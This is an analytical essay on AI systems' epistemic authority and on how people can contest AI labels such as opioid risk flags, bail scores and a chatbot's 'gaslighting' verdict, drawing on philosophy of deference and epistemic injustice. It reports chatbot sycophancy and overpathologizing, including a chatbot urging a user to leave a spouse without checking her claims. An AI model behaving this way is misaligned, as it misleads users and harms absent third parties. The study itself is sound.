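# The epistemic authority of AI systems and people's ability to contest their interpretations

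## What it means for an AI to label a situation, and for a person to object

A source has epistemic authority when it is in a better position than you to know about some domain, and its word therefore carries special weight for you, as a cardiologist's does about hearts. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices now give similar weight to software that scores people, and many people consult chatbots about their own symptoms and marriages. Much of the output consists of labels, such as that a patient is at risk of addiction, a defendant is dangerous, or a partner is abusive. A system is contestable if people can dispute its output, have the dispute considered on its merits, and get the output changed when they are right.

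### Three hypothetical cases

A patient arrives at an emergency department with a kidney stone and asks for something stronger than paracetamol. Software has already used her prescription history to flag her as at high risk of opioid misuse. She filled prescriptions from four doctors last year because her clinic kept losing staff. The doctor on duty sees the flag before he meets her, and she does not know it exists.

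A defendant is waiting for a bail hearing. A program has compared his age, his record and his two missed court dates with the files of past defendants and given him a score of 8 out of 10, which the judge's form shows as "high risk". He missed one of those dates because he was in hospital.

A woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel in which her partner denied ever promising to come to her sister's wedding, though she remembers that he did. The chatbot replies that this is gaslighting, a form of abuse in which one person makes another doubt their own memory, and suggests that she consider whether she is safe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, gives a more extreme example. Over more than 40 messages, a user describes their husband as a covert narcissist and a poisoner. The AI calls the pattern "consistent" and encourages the user to leave at once, without trying to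 verify the claims.

### Fact, classification and framing

The statement that a patient filled prescriptions from four doctors is a factual claim, and a pharmacy's records settle it. "High risk" is a classification, which sorts a person into a category by a rule. Checking it requires the rule, the cut-off, and the later history of other people with the same score. The person's own later behavior is weaker evidence than it seems. If six in ten defendants with a score of 8 miss their next hearing, a man with that score who attends has not refuted it, because four in ten such defendants attend.

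A framing is an interpretation or label that classifies a situation, and so determines which facts and responses count as relevant. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article on mass communication, lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Labelling a quarrel between a man and a woman "gaslighting" does all four: it defines the problem as an assault on her memory, attributes it to his wish for control, judges him to be in the wrong, and suggests that she distance herself from him. "Two people remember a conversation differently" fits the same quarrel but leads to a different response.

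Entman illustrates why framings are hard to check with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read that a disease would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent when the outcomes were given as lives saved, but by 22 per cent when they were given as deaths (400 for certain). The two versions describe identical programmes, so a fact-checker would have passed both. Entman adds that a frame's omissions may matter as much as its contents. The chatbot has only the user's account to go on, but its answer omits the possibility that she is the one who misremembers.

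Some labels are numbers, which can make the framing behind them hard to see. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) uses the term "naïve realism" for treating a socially constructed category, such as employability, as objectively measurable and predictable by an algorithm. People can make the same mistake with the bail score. Somebody chose missed court dates as the outcome to predict, but a judge who reads "high risk" may well think of violence.

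Evidence can still challenge a framing. Gaslighting, as the chatbot uses the word, implies that the partner is making her doubt her memory, and old messages or a friend who was in the room could count against that. But finding such evidence takes longer than checking pharmacy records, and the framing itself gives no reason to look for it.

### Having authority and being treated as having it

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes a source that is in a substantially better position than you to get at the truth from one that you merely believe is. Jäger calls a source a recognised authority only when you hold this belief and it is true. The margin has to be substantial because a source that is right 80 per cent of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. A source is also an authority only for a given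 domain and a given period.

Epistemic authority is limited to a domain, which matters here because one label can span several domains. The software may predict opioid misuse across ten thousand patients better than any doctor does, but it has no information about why this patient had four prescribers, and she is the better source on that question. The chatbot may draw on more research about abusive relationships than its user will ever know, but she is far better placed to establish what her partner promised.

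Tone tends to hide this. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) use a distinction from the study of conversation: epistemic status is a speaker's right or access to know something, while epistemic stance is how certain the speaker sounds. A chatbot can sound as certain about a stranger's motives as about the name of a capital city. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) contrast epistemic authority with "institutional advantage", where standing or market position takes the place of grounds. They are writing about official warnings against seeing AI as humanlike, but the contrast also fits the bail form, because the score seems authoritative partly because the court put it there. Philosophers disagree about how much weight a real authority deserves and whether its verdict should displace one's own reasons.

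It also matters whether a person is the system's user or its subject. The user talks to or operates the system, and the subject is the person its output describes. When the doctor or the judge uses a system, the subject is the patient or the defendant. The woman using the chatbot is both user and subject, because the answer describes her as a victim. Her partner is also a subject, but is absent from the conversation and may never hear of it. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that the public's distrust of AI is largely the distrust of subjects, who fear that a system will wrongly mark them as untrustworthy, and that doubts about whether the technology works do not explain it.

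### The stages of an objection

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) traced how an injury becomes a dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they saw their breathlessness as a problem (naming), held the employer or the manufacturer responsible (blaming), and asked for a remedy (claiming). According to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential disputes end in the early steps, before they reach any institution.

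To contest an AI's label successfully, a person has to notice that it could be wrong, trust themselves enough to object, have words for the alternative, have someone to tell, get that person to take the objection seriously, and get the label changed. A confident label can stop them at any of these steps.

The patient cannot begin to object, because she notices only a curt doctor and a weak painkiller and has no reason to connect them with software. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure in which people are told about a decision and their option to contest it, given an explanation and a way to lodge a challenge, and then given a review. Her flag came with none of these. The chatbot user has read her label, but she has trouble questioning it because it was based on her own account and so fits everything she said.

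A defendant who suspects a mistake in his score of 8 may still doubt himself, because he assumes that somebody has done the arithmetic. Knowles and colleagues write that being judged untrustworthy by an algorithm is "cause for self-reflection". The label "gaslighting" affects self-trust differently. A user who accepts it becomes surer of her memory, perhaps rightly, but she also comes to see any second thoughts in her partner's favour as a symptom of what he has done to her.

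People may lack the words to contest a label. Entman notes that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. The patient can say "I am not an addict", but that keeps the conversation on addiction. A phrase like "fragmented care" would help her, but it is a term for people who run clinics. The chatbot user may half suspect that she and her partner both remember quarrels in their own favor, but there is no common word for this. Philosophers consider the lack of shared concepts for one's experience a form of epistemic injustice.

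A person who objects also needs someone to tell. The patient could tell the doctor, but the doctor did not write the software and may be unable to edit the flag. The defendant can tell his lawyer, who may have only ten minutes for the case. The partner has nobody to tell, because the chat has no place for a third party's account.

An objection receives uptake when someone understands it and weighs it as a reason, even if they end up rejecting it. Bortolotti describes one way uptake fails in clinical encounters, where a practitioner challenges or reinterprets a patient's report of their feelings or concerns before engaging with it. People who expect such treatment may not object at all. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software showed shortfalls at branches, and the Post Office assumed that the people running them had stolen the money. Knowles and colleagues write that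 many of these people paid because they knew nobody would believe them over the system.

Uptake is hard to recognise in a chatbot. A model can validate the user without giving the objection due weight, and it can drop its claim merely because the user pushed. When Alnasser and colleagues put scripted challenges to 14 models, the replies validated the user in 85 per cent of cases and kept the original claim in 65 per cent. A model that kept its claim may still have given the objection due weight.

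A successful objection may not remove the label. A doctor may believe a flagged patient and treat her, but the next hospital still sees the flag. The wording of a decision can also prevent a person from getting it corrected. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) discusses Chinook, a tool Canadian immigration officers use to process applications and select standardised reasons for refusal. It quotes an observation from one court case that language about insufficient evidence is replacing language that signals doubt about an applicant's credibility. If officers still refuse applicants because they doubt their credibility, those applicants may lose the safeguards and avenues of appeal that apply when credibility is in question.

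### Labels that count objection as confirmation

In Thomas Dekker's play *The Honest Whore* (1604), a man asks whether he can be mad and not know it. An officer answers, "That proves you mad, because you know it not." The sociologist Gong (2017) quotes these lines alongside a modern clinical statement that most people with schizophrenia have poor insight into their illness, and that this seems to be part of the illness.

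Like the officer's reply, the labels "denial", "defensiveness" and "drug-seeking" come with the expectation that the person they fit will reject them. A patient who insists that her pain is real is doing what a drug-seeker would do, and a partner who protests that he made no promise is saying what a gaslighter would say.

Treating a denial as evidence for a label is sometimes sound, but only if people whom the label fits deny it more often than people whom it does not fit. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients flagged for opioid misuse do misuse opioids, and that 80 per cent of those 30 deny it, as do 95 per cent of the other 70. Then 24 of the 90.5 expected denials come from misusers, so a patient's denial lowers the probability that she misuses opioids from 30 per cent to about 27 per cent. More generally, if an admission would make the label more probable, a failure to admit must make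 it less probable, if only slightly. A doctor who takes both as confirmation is not treating the patient's answer as evidence. Something more specific than a denial, such as a story that changes between visits, could justify greater suspicion.

Psychiatry has long argued over this in debates about "insight". *When Lay Knowledge is a Symptom* (2022), a study of hospital staff and patients, found that the concept helped construct an ideal patient who complies and agrees with psychiatric explanations, and that it made dissent seem less legitimate. *Insight into “Insight”*, an essay on the website Psychiatry at the Margins, argues that lack of insight is a real phenomenon whether or not people talk about it, and distinguishes it from the use of the label to justify forced treatment. That distinction seems right, and it also applies to AI. Some patients do deny addictions they have, and some partners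 do gaslight, but applying either label requires evidence other than the person's objection to it.

Bye and Kuhlmann write that once an institution presumes a user incompetent, it treats the user's testimony as a symptom, and the user has no clear procedure for restoring the legitimacy of their account. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, includes two harms of this sort: "overpathologizing", which frames normal emotional reactions as clinical disorders, and gaslighting, defined as distorting or invalidating the user's lived experience. A chatbot that answered a user's every doubt about its label for her situation with "victims often feel that way" would come close to gaslighting by this definition.

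### Automation bias, sycophancy and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The doctor who reads the flag and never asks about the four prescribers shows this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI.

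Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If a user voices a suspicion, the model may restate it more confidently, and the user may mistake the restatement for an independent opinion.

Calibration is the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. A bail tool is well calibrated if, of every 100 defendants it gives a 60 per cent chance of missing court, about 60 miss it. A calibration test cannot show whether "dangerous" is the right word for those 60.

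### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophers can work out by argument when deference is reasonable and when disbelief is unjust, but not how often either occurs. Experimenters know the right answer and can measure whether people notice a wrong label, but the participants seldom have their own pain or liberty at stake. Tests of models show how their replies change when a user challenges them. Alnasser and colleagues used templates in four-turn conversations, and Lee and colleagues deliberately steered simulated clients towards the worst replies they could get, so neither study gives a rate for ordinary use.

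Conversation records come from ordinary use, but they usually contain only one side of a quarrel, so a researcher who read the gaslighting exchange could not tell whether the label was true. Interviews and surveys add what people remember and are willing to report. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have limited access to real interaction data and that long-term evidence is scarce. Trials of design features can isolate one stage, for instance by testing whether doctors question a flag more often if they must first write down their own judgement.

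Legal cases and case histories give the fullest view of uptake and correction, but they cover only people whose objections got far enough to be recorded. They leave out, for example, patients who never learned they had been flagged.

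## Philosophical arguments about when to defer to an AI

When an authority disagrees with you, you can drop your own reasons and adopt its view, or you can weigh its view against those reasons. Philosophers developed both positions for human experts, and several now apply them to AI. The choice affects whether an objection can change a conclusion. For example, a doctor who drops every reason except an AI system's verdict has decided in advance not to be persuaded by the patient's explanation.

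### Preemption and the track-record argument

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for setting aside your own reasons when you defer to an authority. She holds that you should take someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to give you the truth than working it out yourself. Under her preemption condition, the authority's belief then becomes a reason that, in the words Jäger quotes, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Jäger divides this into two demands, that you adopt the authority's belief, including its degree of confidence, and that you base it only on the fact that the authority holds it. You need not forget your old reasons. A patient whose cardiologist calls her palpitations harmless still knows that her father died of a heart attack, but she no longer counts that when judging the danger.

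Zagzebski's main support is the track-record argument, which comes from the political and legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If you always follow someone who makes fewer mistakes than you do, your rate of mistakes falls to theirs, but if you follow them only some of the time, it stays higher. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, gives an example in which an authority is 78 per cent confident of a claim and you have reasons against it. If you factor in those reasons, your confidence ends up below 78 per cent, further from the figure most likely to be right. Zagzebski accepts that if you defer, your beliefs will no longer reflect all your evidence, but she cares more about having true beliefs. She also allows you to stop deferring. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should no longer treat her as an authority.

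The argument works only if your own reasons add nothing to what the authority already knows. Jäger doubts that this condition holds, and retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. Bocheński calculated that he should pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him without explanation to fly at 5,500 feet through C and D. Bocheński obeyed, though nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered his calculations.

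The preemptionists Constantin and Grundmann answer that a question leaves the authority's domain once the layperson has a way of settling it that is at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and you look up on a clear evening and see none, you may trust your eyes. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even when you do see the comet. If the answer holds, it greatly limits the deference owed to AI labels. The patient who knows why she had four prescribers and the woman who remembers what her partner promised are in the same position as the person looking at the sky, so preemption would not require either of them to defer on that point.

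### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Under Jäger's fullest definition, an epistemic authority must have a substantial and recognised advantage in a domain and be able and prepared to help you reach your epistemic goals. Its authority is relative to a particular good, such as knowledge or understanding. The definition also distinguishes an AI system's users from the people it assesses. Software that flags a patient may help the doctor reach a conclusion, but nobody set it up to help the patient reach one.

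Authorities in the usual sense have beliefs and communicate them, but most philosophers doubt that current AI systems have beliefs. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) addresses this problem. People already relate to AI systems much as laypeople relate to experts. They consult a source that is more accurate than they are and whose reasoning they cannot follow. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald considers three responses: denying that language models are authorities, granting them beliefs, or changing the definition of authority. He chooses the third. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth for you to adopt the attitude they suggest. This is reasonable if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

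The new definition may be too broad. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Bell proposes leaving the concept unchanged and reasoning about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, unless there is a relevant difference between them. For example, to choose between two AI systems, you would compare their track records and look for signs of bias, as you would with two experts.

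Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy makes a system an expert whom people are obliged to believe. They argue that an expert needs understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. In their view, a person who has successfully made a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. The University of Zurich's bioethics institute, summarising the paper, adds that AI systems, including language models, can hold only "weak authority" in certain contexts. On this view the opioid software's flag is not an expert by itself, but a doctor who knows how the software works and can relate the flag to the patient in front of her may be part of an expert hybrid. The argument is most convincing for software that only computes a risk score, and more open to dispute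 for a language model that can answer follow-up questions.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that the comparison between AI and experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Hauswald and Ferrario's group could agree that an accurate score is good evidence but would still disagree about what its user can expect when new facts emerge. An expert who understands a case can see which conclusions a new fact undermines, whereas a risk score stays the same when a doctor learns that the patient's clinic kept losing staff.

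Other critics focus on responsibility. Mizrahi argues that systems that cannot answer for their outputs do not deserve epistemic respect, and Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machine "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This requirement seems too strong as an account of evidence, since a smoke alarm gives you a reason to believe there is a fire whether or not its maker accepts liability. It is more persuasive as an account of what people need when a system labels them, because a defendant labelled "dangerous" has nobody to dispute the label with if nobody accepts responsibility for it.

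### Lange's objections to AI preemptionism

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) grants that some AI systems may qualify as authorities, partly because they outperform human experts on tasks such as reading certain scans. AI preemptionism is the view that a user should let such a system's output replace their own reasons for or against a claim. The track-record argument for preemption looks even stronger for AI than for human experts, since a system does not get tired and can improve faster than a person gains experience. Lange nevertheless argues that AI worsens three known problems with preemption: uncritical deference, entrenchment and the loss of one's own grounds.

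An authority may lack a reason that the layperson has, which creates a risk of uncritical deference. Users of an AI system with an impressive record may assume that it accounts for their reasons. A doctor might suppose that the opioid software allows for patients whose clinics lose staff, when it has only a list of prescriptions. She could ask a human colleague whether they had considered this. Lange infers this risk from the opacity and success of AI systems, but does not measure how often users make the assumption.

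The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises the objection from entrenchment. People who grow up among extremists will pick extremists as their authorities, and preemption then requires them to set aside the reasons that might have corrected them. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities if authority requires real superiority, though he admits that this does not help people who pick the wrong leaders. Lange thinks AI makes the practical problem worse because algorithms shape what people see, often without their noticing, and AI systems show few of the signs that expose a bad human authority, such as hesitation or a failure to follow the standards of a field.

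Jäger uses the term "unhinging" for the way preemption detaches your belief from your own reasons, which may have been good. When you defer to a human expert, you can often reconstruct the reasoning that replaced yours. Lange argues that if you defer to an opaque system, you give up your reasons and get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis may not know which features of the case it depended on. If the patient then says that one of her symptoms began before the illness, the doctor may listen sympathetically but cannot tell whether this matters, and so cannot give the objection uptake.

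### The total evidence view and its four conditions

Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh alongside your other reasons. Jäger reports an argument for this view by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy. Suppose an authority believes a claim and you have separate evidence for it. If the two are independent and neither makes the other less likely, the claim is more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone, and you would lose that extra support if you followed the preemption view.

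Lange's rule is to defer to an AI authority by default, but to withhold or revisit deference in any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

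The bail score meets two of these conditions. The defendant's stay in hospital is novel evidence, and a judge who reads the score as a prediction of violence is using it outside its domain. The chatbot's use of the word "gaslighting" is also outside its domain, unless somebody has tested the chatbot on quarrels that only one side has described to it.

Lange writes these conditions for the user, but the subject often has the novel evidence. The patient knows about her clinic and the doctor does not, so the condition protects her only if the doctor asks her and believes her answer. Prejudice may keep the doctor from believing her. Users can also easily abuse the condition. A judge who feels he can read a defendant's face has a reason the program did not consider, and Lange's wording does not require him to show that faces predict anything.

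The rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user simply defers when none of the conditions applies, and preemptionists also recognise exceptions. According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann holds that laypeople can always test a supposed authority without expertise by checking whether other authorities disagree, whether the reasoning contains logical mistakes, and whether the claim implies something that another discipline has shown to be false. These tests overlap with Lange's conditions about conflict and reliability. The main practical disagreement is about novel evidence, which is what most people who contest a label have to offer.

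Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Narrow tools for reading medical images come closest, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. For systems that fall short, even a preemptionist has no reason to demand that users drop their own view.

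### Models that give reasons

Lange's objections fit a system that returns only a verdict. A chatbot gives reasons, and its user can ask for more and check some of them. If a chatbot tells a patient that two of her medicines interact and explains how, she can look it up and then hold the belief on her own grounds. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but helps others find new reasons and organize their old ones. A chatbot would do some of this if it asked the woman whether anybody else had heard her partner's promise. The objection about losing one's grounds is therefore much weaker for conversational models, at least where users can check what the models tell them.

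Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can reliably pass on information but lack reflective justification, meaning a grasp of why a claim is true. The reasons a model gives may also differ from those that produced its answer. This difference matters when the user has to take the explanation on trust, but it hardly matters for a proof or a drug interaction, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

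Whether a conversational model encourages uncritical deference depends on how it responds to new facts. Lange suggests that a user who has a reason the AI may have missed can prompt it for an updated assessment. This is an advantage over a risk score. But a sycophantic model may drop its claim as readily for a bad reason as for a good one, in which case the user can't learn from its change of mind whether her reason was good. She would learn more if the model had first kept its claim despite an irrelevant objection.

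Entrenchment seems at least as serious for chatbots as for other systems. Someone who describes their marriage to a chatbot every evening gets replies built on their own descriptions, and a second chatbot that reads the same descriptions is a poor check on the first. The signs people use to judge other sources may not help much either. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new challenge. Careful prose, for instance, used to suggest that the writer had taken care over the content.

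A preemptionist can accept much of this and still say that an expert's reasons can mislead people as well as help them. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann partly blames distrust of experts on the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction. A patient who cannot assess cardiology may reject a correct diagnosis because the explanation sounds weak, or accept a wrong one because the explanation sounds good. On this view, she would do better to ask only how often the source is right. Arnon Keren, another preemptionist, argues that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, so someone who keeps relying on their own reasons as a precaution is not really trusting. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so you can trust a speaker and still take some precautions.

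Preemptionists also warn that if an authority has already used your reason, you should not add it again, because that would be double counting. Jäger finds this unconvincing for human experts, because when you learn that an expert relies partly on your reason, you learn that it is a good one. The warning applies better to a chatbot whose only evidence is the user's story.

### A worked example

Duijf's *Should one trust experts?* (2021) offers a simple model that helps test these positions. A layperson and an expert both answer a yes/no question. Each has a fixed chance of being right, which does not depend on whether the other is right. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right.

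Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and its user 70 per cent. The probability that only the AI is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that only the user is right is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. They disagree with probability 0.34, and when they do, the AI is right about 79 per cent of the time (0.27/0.34). Now suppose the question concerns the user's own experience and she is right 95 per cent of the time. The probability that only the AI is right is then 0.045, and the probability that only the user is right is 0.095. When they disagree, the AI is right about 32 per cent of the time (0.045/0.14).

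| Cases per 100 questions | User right 70% of the time | User right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 85.5 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 4.5 |
| Only the user right | 7 | 9.5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 79% | 32% |

The user who is right 70 per cent of the time should adopt the AI's answer on either philosophical view, but the views differ about how confident she should be. Under preemption, she should be 90 per cent sure, whatever she thought beforehand. Under the total evidence view, she should be 79 per cent sure if she and the AI disagreed and about 95 per cent sure if they agreed, since they agree on 66 questions in 100 and are both right on 63 of them. These figures average out at 90 but are more informative, so weighing her own opinion need not take her further from the truth. Preemptionists are right, however, that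 weighing it badly would make her less accurate. If she sided with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would get 80 questions in 100 right instead of 90.

An AI's overall accuracy does not settle who should yield on a given point. That depends on how accurate each party is on that kind of question, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time on general medical questions and 70 per cent of the time on patients' own circumstances. If a fifth of the questions are about circumstances, it will score 90 per cent overall. But when it disagrees with a patient who is right about her own circumstances 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it is right is only about 11 per cent, assuming their errors are independent.

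The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic for a chatbot that gets its facts from the user, because if she misremembers a quarrel, both will be wrong about it. Suppose that the AI and the 70 per cent user are both wrong in 7 cases out of 100 instead of 3, with their individual accuracy unchanged. The AI is then right in 23 of 26 disagreements, or 88 per cent, and both are right in 67 of 74 agreements, or 91 per cent. Whether she agrees now makes almost no difference to how likely the AI is to be right, so the preemptionist's flat 90 per cent is nearly correct. For the 95 per cent user, correlated errors make her more likely to be right in a disagreement. If joint errors rise from 0.5 to 4 cases in 100, the AI's chance of being right when they disagree falls from 32 to 14 per cent. Correlation cannot change which party is more likely to be right in a disagreement, because the difference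 between the numbers of cases that each alone gets right always equals the difference in their accuracy.

Duijf's own concern is that experts may not share the layperson's interests. In the model, an expert with conflicting interests recommends whatever suits the expert, so greater competence makes the advice worse for the layperson. If the AI is 90 per cent competent and the user 70 per cent, the user should defer only if their interests align at least 75 per cent of the time. The user may not be able to tell whether they do from the AI's record of good and bad advice, because an adviser who is always competent but aligned 60 per cent of the time gives good advice as often as one who is always aligned but 60 per cent competent. Someone who receives bad advice from a chatbot may likewise be unable to tell whether it made a mistake or was built to please.

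The user's self-knowledge may also be poor. The 95 per cent is her own estimate, and it is more plausible for whether her knee hurts than for what her partner said in March or why he said it. If she is right only 70 per cent of the time, the first column applies, and she will be wrong in about four out of five disagreements where she sticks to her own view. If she thinks 95 and 70 per cent are equally likely to be her true accuracy, she should expect the AI to be right in about 66 per cent of disagreements, and so she should defer to it. She may feel just as certain at 70 per cent accuracy as at 95, so a message from the time of the quarrel would help her more than searching her memory again.

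## Philosophical arguments about AI and the unfair loss of credibility

Lange's condition about novel evidence protects a patient only if the doctor believes her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker named the wrong people suffer when others unfairly discount what they know. Later writers have extended the idea to illness and then to AI, though critics doubt that it fits many of these cases.

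### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their identity. One of Fricker's examples comes from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, because it will not take his word over that of his white accuser. Another comes from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of killing her fiancé, but her fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition.

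Fricker defines prejudice strictly, as a judgement that resists counterevidence, typically because the person who holds it is emotionally invested in it. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) point out in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that she excludes innocent errors and bad luck. She is also less concerned with isolated slights, such as scientists at a conference ignoring a speaker because he is a philosopher of science, than with prejudices that affect a person in many settings, such as work, court and hospital.

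Fricker thinks the main harm of testimonial injustice is that the hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information instead of an informant. A doctor who reads a patient's prescription record without asking her anything gets information from her much as he would from a thermometer. If he treated her as an informant, she could also explain the record, for example by telling him that she saw four doctors because her clinic kept losing staff.

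Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand or communicate their experience because others formed the shared concepts without them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women had trouble explaining what their bosses were doing to them. The bosses also lacked the concept, but they benefited from its absence. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, mothers who had it often believed they were failing at motherhood. Sometimes a concept exists but fits badly, as with the narrator of Edmund White's novel *A Boy's Own Story*, who does not recognise himself in the 1950s idea of a homosexual. Fricker regards this kind of injustice as structural, meaning that no individual commits it.

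In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, Kidd and Carel (2016) argue that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to both kinds of epistemic injustice. They cite a study of 74 doctor's visits in which only 17 patients were able to finish their opening statement and the first interruption came after 18 seconds on average. Stereotypes of "the moaner" and "the drama queen" lower a patient's credibility, and staff who hear a clear account may decide that they caught the patient on a good day. Patients who expect this may stop talking. One woman recalled that she "said nothing" when a consultant told her she needed an operation as she sat half-dressed in a gown that would not close.

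Kidd and Carel also use two narrower concepts from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. Informational prejudice is the assumption that somebody has no relevant information to give, while participatory prejudice is the assumption that somebody cannot judge what is relevant and so has no useful questions to ask. A doctor may take a patient's account of her pain seriously but still dismiss her question about why her file describes her as high risk.

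On hermeneutical injustice, Kidd and Carel think that most ill people have adequate words for their experience, but that clinics give those words little or no role in decisions. They object that doctors are too quick to discount everything a patient says because the patient doesn't know medicine. They accept that ill people are not always reliable, since dementia or psychosis can impair judgement.

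### Too much credibility for the machine

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* that when a person contradicts an algorithm, testimonial injustice involves hearers giving the algorithm too much credibility as well as giving the person too little.

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), the philosopher of technology Giorgia Pozzi connects AI with the unfair loss of credibility. If an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor does not have to wonder whether the patient is honest about the pain. With chronic pain, the patient's report may be the only evidence, so the doctor looks for signs that the patient can be trusted. Fricker calls such signs markers of trustworthiness, and her example of a bad one is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that doctors now use opioid risk scores as markers of this kind.

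She objects that a score describes a group of people who share certain attributes, and that doctors have no right to apply it to a patient without looking at that patient's circumstances. Taken strictly, this would rule out a good deal of ordinary medicine, which also applies group statistics to individuals. The objection is stronger when a doctor could learn more by asking the patient a question but the score discourages the doctor from asking.

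Overrating a program can lower people's credibility even if nobody thinks badly of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients misuse opioids and all 1,000 deny it. The program flags 80 of the misusers and 180 of the other 900 patients. Of the 260 flagged patients, 180 are telling the truth, so a flagged patient's denial deserves about 69 per cent confidence. A doctor who thinks the program wrongly flags only 45 patients will have 36 per cent confidence in that denial (45 out of 80 + 45).

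Suppose that patients with several chronic illnesses misuse opioids no more often than other patients, but that the software wrongly flags 315 of every 900 who do not misuse them, perhaps because they see more specialists. When a flagged patient in this group denies misuse, the denial deserves about 80 per cent confidence, but the doctor still gives it 36 per cent. The doctor is wrong only about the software, but these patients lose the most credibility as a result.

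Pozzi adds that a colleague can notice and correct one doctor's bias, but a score reaches every doctor who looks the patient up, and none of them can change it. She calls this a "contestability vacuum". Symons and Alvarado (2022) trace a similar problem to opacity. According to Kay and colleagues, Symons and Alvarado discuss a prisoner who lost his chance of parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and who stayed in prison after presenting evidence for his case. He had trouble showing that the program's result was wrong because nobody outside the company behind it knew how it worked. Symons and Alvarado also distinguish wronging someone as a knower from causing them material loss. On that view, a board that ignores a prisoner's evidence wrongs him even if it would have refused him parole anyway.

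### Systems that fix what a word means

Pozzi's other article, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), is about hermeneutical injustice. She coins the term "automated hermeneutical appropriation" for cases where a system sets the meaning of a shared concept without human oversight, making it harder for doctors and patients to understand each other. This is an injustice only if it also puts people at a disadvantage, particularly those who already have little say in how others describe them.

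Pozzi's example is the concept of addiction. Instead of applying the medical definition, the software combines indirect signs, such as the number of prescribers, and its success is measured by whether doctors write fewer prescriptions. Doctors nevertheless read its output as a statement about addiction. Pozzi accepts some power to interpret, such as that of a physician who reads a CT scan, because the physician has earned it through training and experience.

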